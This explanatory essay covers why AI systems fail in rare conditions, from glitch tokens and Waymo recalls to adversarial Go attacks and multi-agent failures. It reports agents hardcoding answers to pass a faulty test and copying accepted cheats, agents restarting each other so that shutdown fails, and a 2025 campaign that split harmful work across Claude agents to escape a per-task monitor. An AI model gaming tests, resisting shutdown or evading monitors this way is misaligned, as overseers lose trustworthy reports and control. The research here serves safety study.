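In language models, a gap in the training data can be as small as a single token. Before training, developers choose the model's vocabulary by running a program over a sample of text and giving frequent strings their own tokens. Training then adjusts the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. The training text often differs from the sample used to choose the vocabulary. If a string is common in that sample but almost absent from the training text, its token's numbers stay close to their random starting values.

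The best-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username that had a token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's early GPT models. Prompts that contained it produced bizarre replies. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find such tokens automatically. They looked for tokens whose weights appeared to have hardly changed during training, then prompted the model to repeat each one. Repeating a word is normally easy for a language model, so a failure is good evidence that the token is under-trained. They found under-trained tokens in a wide range of models.

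*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives the same explanation, that these "glitch tokens" appear too rarely in the training text for the model to learn stable representations of them. They can make a model produce incoherent output or break its developer's policies. Researchers were still working on repairs in October 2026, when *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposed splitting the affected text into different tokens without changing the model's weights.

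An under-trained token is a learned weakness that can exist even when every line of code is correct. Ordinary test questions almost never contain one, but a user who pastes in a long list of usernames is much more likely to include one.

### How a rare weakness becomes a common failure

The overall failure rate of a system depends on how often it meets each condition and how often it fails there. If the conditions don't overlap and together cover every case, then

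failure rate = Σ (frequency of condition c) × (probability of failure in condition c)

where Σ means adding up over all conditions.

Suppose a system fails half the time under a certain condition. If the condition occurs in 1 case in 10,000, it adds 0.5 × 0.0001, or 0.005%, to the failure rate. If it occurs in 1 case in 50, it adds 0.5 × 0.02, or 1%. These failures are now 200 times as common, although the system is the same. A test of 1,000 random cases has only about a 10% chance of including the condition at the first frequency, so the developers may never have seen it. The same arithmetic applies to faults in ordinary code, such as the Claude Code bug that appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour.

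A failure rate can therefore rise because a difficult condition becomes more common, or because a change to the system makes it fail more often in a condition it used to handle. Waymo's robotaxis show why it can be hard to tell which has happened.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or holding out its stop arm, and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses after stopping for them, before the signals ended.

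The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on October 17 in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and explained the problem in its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A new version of the software, released on August 20 and widely deployed in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car past the bus while its stop arm was still out.

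Waymo traced the earliest known case to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. It knew of no collisions and 12 related traffic citations, all between September 25 and November 14. Engineers corrected the software across the fleet between November 5 and 17. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a bus over getting out of its way.

Waymo wrote that the priority-vehicle feature had been present earlier and that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. School buses were not a new condition either. On Waymo's account, the second factor in the formula changed when an update to one part of the system made another part fail in a situation it had handled before. This fits the rule from Sculley and colleagues that changing anything changes everything.

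### After the school-bus fix

The incidents continued after the correction. The Austin school district reported five in November after a software update (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until November 17. That delay can't explain two more incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026.

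The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, published preliminary findings on the first of these in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car, which was empty, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then drove past. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

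This failure differed from the one in the recall because the car had stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. But even in clear weather and daylight, the software did not recognise the signals with enough certainty to decide without help. The NTSB has not explained why, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The repair therefore did not remove the problem, though it may have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the repair, while the period afterwards includes most of a year, so even a much lower rate could have produced most of the incidents.

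Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received "no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Citations are an imperfect measure because they count only violations that are detected. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the reports came from Austin because its school buses have enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relied on witnesses.

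### Closed freeway lanes

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a sign saying a freeway ramp was closed and entered a construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

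In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow a car that might have entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on June 25, and all its driverless vehicles had the update by June 29.

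*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated the software again so that the cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on November 19 Waymo filed a recall covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo said that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was still working on a permanent remedy. Until it could lower the probability of failure, it kept its cars off freeways, which reduced the frequency of the condition in the formula to zero.

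The incidents came in clusters: five cars on one day, seven on another and three on a third. A road closure that confuses one human driver may not confuse the next, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a closure that triggers the defect in one car is likely to trigger it in others that arrive before the company reacts.

These filings don't show which factor in the formula had changed. The June recall covers systems produced since March 2022, but the earliest dated event in it is from April 2026. The defect may have been present for years before the cars met more closures of the kind that triggers it, or later software may have introduced it. Finding out would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered and how many they handled correctly, and Waymo did not include those numbers.

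Other 2026 recalls also concerned uncommon conditions. In May, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads a car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. A second recall on November 19 followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

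### Faulty code or learned weights?

Waymo left the cause-of-defect field on NHTSA's form blank in both the school-bus filing and the June freeway filing. Its descriptions of the defects don't show whether each fault was in hand-written code or in trained weights.

A failure to recognise a construction zone sounds like a learned weakness, because automated cars generally use neural networks to interpret what their cameras and other sensors detect. Giving too much weight to other hazards could result from priorities that programmers wrote by hand or that training set. Waymo joined these two explanations with "and/or", so it did not say whether one or both applied. The flooded-lane defect arose after the system had detected the water, which suggests a fault in the response, but that response could also be coded or learned. For the school buses, Waymo named the features involved and the update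 that triggered them, but did not explain how either worked.

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, writes that trouble with rare situations that have unusual rules is exactly what he would expect from end-to-end machine learning, where one trained system handles everything from the sensors to the driving. For instance, a stop sign on a school bus means something different from the same sign on a post. Koopman explicitly does not claim that this caused the incidents.

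The repeated repairs fit his suspicion. When a programmer corrects a wrong rule, the correction usually applies everywhere the rule does, but training a network on new examples may improve it only in similar situations. However, conventional programs with many interacting rules also need repeated repairs. Waymo's recalls are therefore good evidence that unusual conditions expose defects in a system that otherwise works well, but only weak evidence of which part of the system had the defects.

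### A good average and a bad exception

According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse than people on school-bus violations. Some of Waymo's defenders consider Koopman's point minor. In the January case, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary cars. One reader replied to Koopman that a system that saves many lives overall may be worth having even if it does worse in rare cases.

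Both claims can be true, because an average gives little weight to rare conditions. The numbers in this example are invented but roughly match the claims. Suppose human drivers fail in 100 of every million ordinary situations and at 1% of school-bus stops, while the robotaxi fails in 5 per million and at 10% of stops. If one situation in 100,000 is a school-bus stop, people fail about 100 times per million situations and the robotaxi about 6 times. If the cars instead work mainly around schools at opening time, where one situation in 100 is a school-bus stop, people fail about 199 times per million and the robotaxi about 1,005.

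The example counts every failure equally, although an illegal pass is far less serious than a crash, and Waymo's safety figure concerns serious crashes. The company's record is a strong reason to let the cars drive in the conditions that produced it, but a much weaker one where the mix of conditions is different. The Austin district asked only that Waymo stay away from schools during pick-up and drop-off until it could ensure that the cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

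Koopman adds that past mileage is harder to rely on if the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, because different software drove the earlier safe miles. Waymo stated in its own filing that the behaviour was new.

### Would more data and larger models remove the problem?

One argument is that learned weaknesses are a temporary result of small models and narrow data. A broader training set would cover situations that are now unfamiliar, and a larger model would have the capacity to learn exceptions as well as the main rule.

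The mathematics partly supports this. Suppose there are 1,000 rare conditions and each makes up 1 case in 100,000, so that together they account for 1% of cases. If a training set contains n random cases, the expected share of future cases from conditions missing from it is

1,000 × p × (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is 0.00001. With 10,000 training cases, that share is 0.90%. With 100,000 it is 0.37%, and with a million it is less than 0.0001%. (One example of a condition may not be enough to learn it, so a real network would need more.)

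The calculation assumes that the training cases come from the same mix as the future ones. More data of the same kind will eventually include every rare case in that mix but may never include a new kind of case, which is why a million photographs taken under yellowish lamps would not have helped the apple sorter.

Experiments also give some support to the optimists' view that more training data helps. In D'Amour's tests, BiT, which was trained on much more data than ResNet-50, correctly classified 55.5% of the pixelated photographs, compared with ResNet-50's 19.7%. But when the contrast changed, copies of BiT disagreed with each other more than copies of ResNet-50 did, so the extra data raised accuracy without determining how a particular copy would behave.

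Newer results on language models are similarly mixed. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' accuracy on the same tasks with the input in order and thoroughly shuffled. The table shows both accuracies, as percentages, for three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba.

| Task | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 96.5 → 69.0 | 98.5 → 86.5 | 98.0 → 95.0 |
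| Maths | 94.5 → 56.0 | 95.0 → 70.0 | 98.0 → 65.0 |
| Analogy | 38.5 → 6.5 | 44.5 → 15.0 | 68.5 → 15.5 |

On the context task, the larger models nearly overcame the problem. On shuffled maths inputs, the largest model did no better than the middle one. The analogy task is the most troubling for anyone who relies on ordinary tests, because going from 8 to 14 billion weights raised the ordinary score by 24 points but the shuffled score by only half a point, which is well within chance variation. Shuffling can make a question harder for people too, so some of the loss may be unavoidable, but that would not explain why model size helped so much on one task and so little on another.

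Size can strengthen a shortcut. *Chimera* covers Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion weights. The larger models had smaller gaps between how well they recognised the objects in a diagram and how well they did harder tasks with it, but they also tended to show a stronger knowledge-recall shortcut. This is probably because a model that has stored more facts can answer more questions without using the diagram, and training doesn't discourage this as long as the answers are right.

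All of these models are much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which may well handle shuffled questions and odd diagrams better. The results suggest that size doesn't reliably close such gaps, though it clearly often helps. A larger model with broader data usually fails less often overall, and its remaining failures occur in rarer conditions, where testers have more trouble finding them.

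Broader data also can't protect a system from defects introduced by later updates. Waymo's cars had been driving among school buses before August 2025, without this defect according to the company. An update to the prediction method then introduced it.

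## Why do faults appear when several AI systems interact?

Other AI systems can put a network in an unfamiliar situation, just as new lamps and software updates can. An opponent can steer a game into positions that training never covered, and a teammate can pass on a wrong number or a bad example. Copies of one system can also run into trouble at the same time and overwhelm whatever was supposed to help them. Testing one system alone can miss all of these problems.

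### An opponent that searches for weaknesses

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

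KataGo learned by playing against itself (self-play) and adjusting its weights to predict good moves and winners. This should leave few weaknesses, because each side gains by exploiting the other's mistakes. Mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether real self-play comes close to this by training a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. A random player would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers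 first trained the adversary against an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as it improved.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

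Researchers repeated the training against a version of KataGo protected by an added rule, and the resulting adversary used a different method. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The method also works against the ordinary KataGo, which doesn't have the added rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
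| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo. The adversary plays Go poorly, and human amateurs beat it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

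Self-play probably failed to remove the weakness because both sides shared it. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, it is unlikely to attack one, so the mistake goes uncorrected. Such rings also hardly ever occur in normal games, so the mistake rarely affects the result of a training game. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to remove the exploits that are easy to discover, leaving those that KataGo would seldom find by itself.

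The formula for a system's failure rate multiplies the frequency of each condition by the probability of failure in it. The adversary raised the frequency by making a position that almost never occurs in ordinary games occur in nearly every game it played. Because opponents don't choose positions at random, a random sample of ordinary games measures only how well KataGo plays on average.

### How far the defences held

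Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these rings. This worked against the existing adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence further and added two others. A newly trained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the adversary won 27% at 65,536 visits, so more search helped KataGo considerably. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.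 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. A new adversary then beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even at 65,536 visits.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo won most games against all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, still beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096 visits.

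The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the use of convolutional networks. KataGo and probably all the other Go programs with the same weakness used these networks, which build up their assessment of the board from small neighbourhoods and might well misjudge a ring that stretches across half the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program based on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. An adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with rings, which makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. They suspect self-play, because training a program only against an opponent with its own strength and habits does little to encourage exploration.

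All three defences made attacks harder or increased the computation they needed, and training against any fixed attack took little computation. None stopped an adversary that could train against the defended program. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program. The obstacle was finding the attacks, which over their nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Their latest results are for the May 2024 network, so they don't show how well later versions of KataGo resist attacks.

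### When copies fail together

No opponent is needed for a shared weakness to cause trouble. Suppose a company runs ten systems and each fails in 1% of cases. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same case is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

or one in 100 billion billion. If the ten are identical copies that receive the same input and always respond to it in the same way, they all fail together in 1% of cases.

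Ten independent systems and ten copies of one system both average 0.1 failures per case. At least one of the independent systems fails in 9.6% of cases, compared with 1% for the copies. A company that tracks only the failure rate per system therefore can't tell whether its systems will fail one at a time or all at once. Even a partial overlap can make them all fail together. If half of each system's failures come from a weakness that all ten share, they all fail together in about 0.5% of cases, even if their other failures are independent.

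Waymo's robotaxis had a problem of this kind on December 20, 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the cut affected up to 130,000 customers at one point and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo gives its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it crosses. With so many lights out, many cars did this at about the same time. The requests piled up, and the cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams. Waymo eventually paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

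Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose the people who answer can handle 40 requests a minute, and only 10 arrive each minute on an ordinary day, so hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

According to Waymo, each car did what its designers intended. Asking for help when unsure is a sensible rule for one car, and Waymo said the rule had worked in smaller power cuts. The company had introduced it early on and was adapting it to the size of its fleet. The defect arose because many cars followed the same rule while the capacity to answer them was limited. Testing a single car could not have revealed this, because a single car would have got its answer promptly.

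Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street might require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately. Waymo planned to give every car information about power cuts so that it could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. It is unclear how much the cars contributed to the jams. Waymo named the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights as the main causes, and didn't publish how many cars had stopped or for how long.

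AI systems can share weaknesses without being copies of each other. Human players have used the ring attack against several Go programs from different developers. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, transferred much less well, winning 6.1% of games against one of the other programs and 3.5% against another. The differences between the programs were enough to disrupt its memorised attack, but people who understood the idea could still beat them.

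Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

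### Errors that travel down a chain

Developers also connect AI systems so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Many of these systems are agents, programs in which a language model uses tools and works through a task in steps. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and each step is right 99% of the time. If nothing corrects the mistakes, the whole job is right

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

or about 82% of the time. For 100 steps the figure is 37%.

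Checking each step can make the whole job much more reliable. If a check after every step catches and repairs nine in ten mistakes, each step is right 99.9% of the time and the 20-step job is right about 98% of the time. If the checker misses many of the same mistakes as the worker and catches only half of them all, the job is right about 90% of the time.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of agents that act on each other's output without checking it. A forecasting agent at a factory misreads "10.5K" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books lorries and warehouses. Only the forecasting agent made a mistake, and the others did their jobs competently using the wrong number. A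 human buyer would probably have asked why demand had risen tenfold.

*EAIR* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real records. An AI auditor read 100 traces from seven frameworks, where a trace is a log of what the agents in a team wrote and did. It repeatedly found that an early agent made an error or expressed a doubt, and the doubt was lost when the work passed to the next agent, which treated the result as an established fact. The auditor had to cite a passage for every finding, so its findings can be checked, but they may still be wrong.

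In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled the reference catalogue of these failures. Working with expert annotators, they studied 150 traces closely and identified 14 types of failure in three categories. They then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. The descriptions in the table follow a summary in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). The last column is an interpretation and not part of the catalogue.

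| Category | What goes wrong | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Work goes to the wrong agent, or nothing handles errors | The team's set-up |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Agents misunderstand each other or pursue conflicting goals | Either the set-up or the model |
| Task verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check is too weak | The set-up if there is no check, the model if a checker approves wrong work |

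The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree on half of the labels by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 94%. This shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but confirming that they identified the true cause of each failure would require changing the supposed cause and running the AI systems again.

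Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all 14 types of failure. Their traces came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models probably misunderstand fewer messages, and a capable agent may add a check that its designers forgot. But the last agent in a team can't compare the result with the original request if the team's design never gives it that request, however capable its model is.

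*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, found that the catalogue is still a strong baseline. Its new method derives a separate list of failures from each system's traces, because some failures are specific to a particular role or subject.

### How cheating spreads among agents

An AI agent can pass on a behavior to other agents, as well as a wrong fact. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents that rarely cheat alone start to cheat after they see another agent do it. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

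Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it. One test was wrong, as if a test of addition expected 2 + 2 to be 5, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

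When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' earlier programs, marked "accepted" if they had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the cheating did not depend on teammates. The team instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and were not given that sentence.

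To find out why the cheat spread, Vaid showed agents the same cheat but varied the record of how it had been received. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied the cheat when it was recorded as accepted, and 68% still did when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Approval matters, but it doesn't fully explain the copying. A cheat also shows agents a method that works on a problem where every honest attempt fails.

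The effect varied between models. One accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In another 2026 experiment that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this may not be a lasting difference between companies.

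Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the agent was planted to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the planted records, because cheating could also cluster where a problem was easy to cheat on.

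A small change in how readily agents copy each other can determine how far a cheat spreads through a network. If a cheater has six neighbours and each copies it with a probability of 10%, it produces 0.6 new cheaters on average, and the cheating tends to die out. At 20%, it produces 1.2, and the cheating grows until the cheaters start to share neighbours. Warnings can lower that probability. When honest agents in the networks posted messages about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%.

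In a team experiment, warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82% when it was accepted.

This is a learned weakness rather than a coding error. No line of code makes gpt-5.6-luna follow an example that breaks a rule, and the software that ran the tests and labelled the results worked as intended. The weights stayed fixed throughout. The wrong test was planted, but the instructions covered that situation, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed them when given the same tests and record. The difference must therefore come mainly from what each model learned in training, which encourages following examples because it is useful in most tasks.

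The habit of cheating did not last long outside the conversation that triggered it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39% of problems if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had seen an empty record. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a planted fault, and Vaid planted most of the first cheats, so the experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

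### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents." This is because a safety test gives evidence only that a system's outputs will stay within certain limits if its inputs are of certain kinds. To join two such systems safely, a developer has to know that the second can handle everything the first can produce. A test of gpt-5.6-luna working alone would support the claim that it rarely cheats, but the test's inputs would not include a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

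Some requirements also apply only to the system as a whole. If ten agents may each spend $1,000 from a shared budget of $5,000, together they can exceed the budget without any agent breaking its own limit. Reid and colleagues describe another hypothetical case, which is less obvious. One agent predicts a surge in demand for old games consoles. A second agent orders a large stock, assuming that prices will stay the same, while a third raises prices by 250% to profit from the surge. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive. The order and the price rise would each have been reasonable without the other.

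Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), applies this to the properties that AI safety researchers care about most. One is corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Anderson cites a result that agents that are corrigible individually can be incorrigible as a group. For example, two agents might each stop when told to, but also have the job of restarting any service that has stopped. An operator who switches them off one at a time can't keep both off, because the one still running restarts the other.

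Anderson gives the real example of a hacking group that used Claude for espionage in 2025. The group divided its campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. A monitor that examined each task on its own had little to flag, because the harm came from combining the tasks.

Some properties of individual agents also hold for the team. If no agent in a team can delete files, and none can gain that ability or get someone outside to do it, the team can't delete files either. Limits on what agents can do carry over more easily than claims about how they tend to behave, because an agent's tendencies can change depending on which other agents it interacts with.

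### When a group is more reliable than its members

Engineers have long used groups to increase reliability, and the argument for doing so is sound. Suppose three systems each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which happens with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. *The Six Sigma Agent* builds on this idea and looks for reliability in redundancy and consensus instead of better individual agents.

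Voting helps much less when the errors overlap. If the three systems share a weakness that makes all of them wrong in 8% of cases, and their remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 8.1% of cases, because voting removes almost all the independent errors but none of the shared ones. Voting can also increase the error rate. On questions where each system is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

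Present language models are closer to the overlapping case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have errors of equal size and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

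ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If the errors of three models have a correlation of ρ = 0.77, the average of their forecasts has 0.85 times the error variance of a single model, so the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that number above 1.3. Three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

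*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, though such a vote can still beat the average model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the group had no way to recognise the right answer. The 98.4% is also weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 people guessing at random among four options would include a right answer about 98.7% of the time.

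In some tasks, a program can recognise a correct answer. For example, if 15 agents each try to write a proof and a proof checker accepts only valid ones, a single success is enough. Extra agents are then useful even if they are copies of the same system, provided that chance makes them try different approaches.

Agents in a group also need to work separately before they compare results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's forecasts and a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents worked in sequence and the later ones did not check whether the earlier evidence had any substance, so the team reported a confident probability with little to support it. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it also makes the agents' errors less independent, and a vote taken afterwards may only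 count how many agents gave in to the others.

A checker is usually safer if it is built on a different model from the system it checks. Kim and colleagues found that when one language model grades another, it marks wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake. Each grader therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. But a checker from a different company can still miss errors, because the best models make many of the same mistakes.

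A model can still be good at checking work done by other copies of itself when checking is easier than doing the work. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. This protected the accepted results, but the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and other agents copied them. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes an experiment to see whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

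## How much can testing show?

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked at a NATO software conference in Rome in October 1969 that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A Wikiquote page, *Edsger W. Dijkstra*, lists this as possibly the earliest record of the remark. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, Dijkstra (1970) argued that trying every possible input would take millions of years even for a simple program, and that a random sample covers so small a share of the cases that it can miss whole classes of critical ones.

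Dijkstra's point holds even for a routine that adds two 32-bit numbers. It has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to test them all. For a network that reads grey photographs of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible inputs has about 24,000 digits.

The remark covers less than people often take it to. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has only a few possible inputs, a tester can try them all and prove it correct. Even when there are too many, the tests settle the inputs they tried. (Language models weaken this last point, because the same prompt can get a different answer when the server is busier.)

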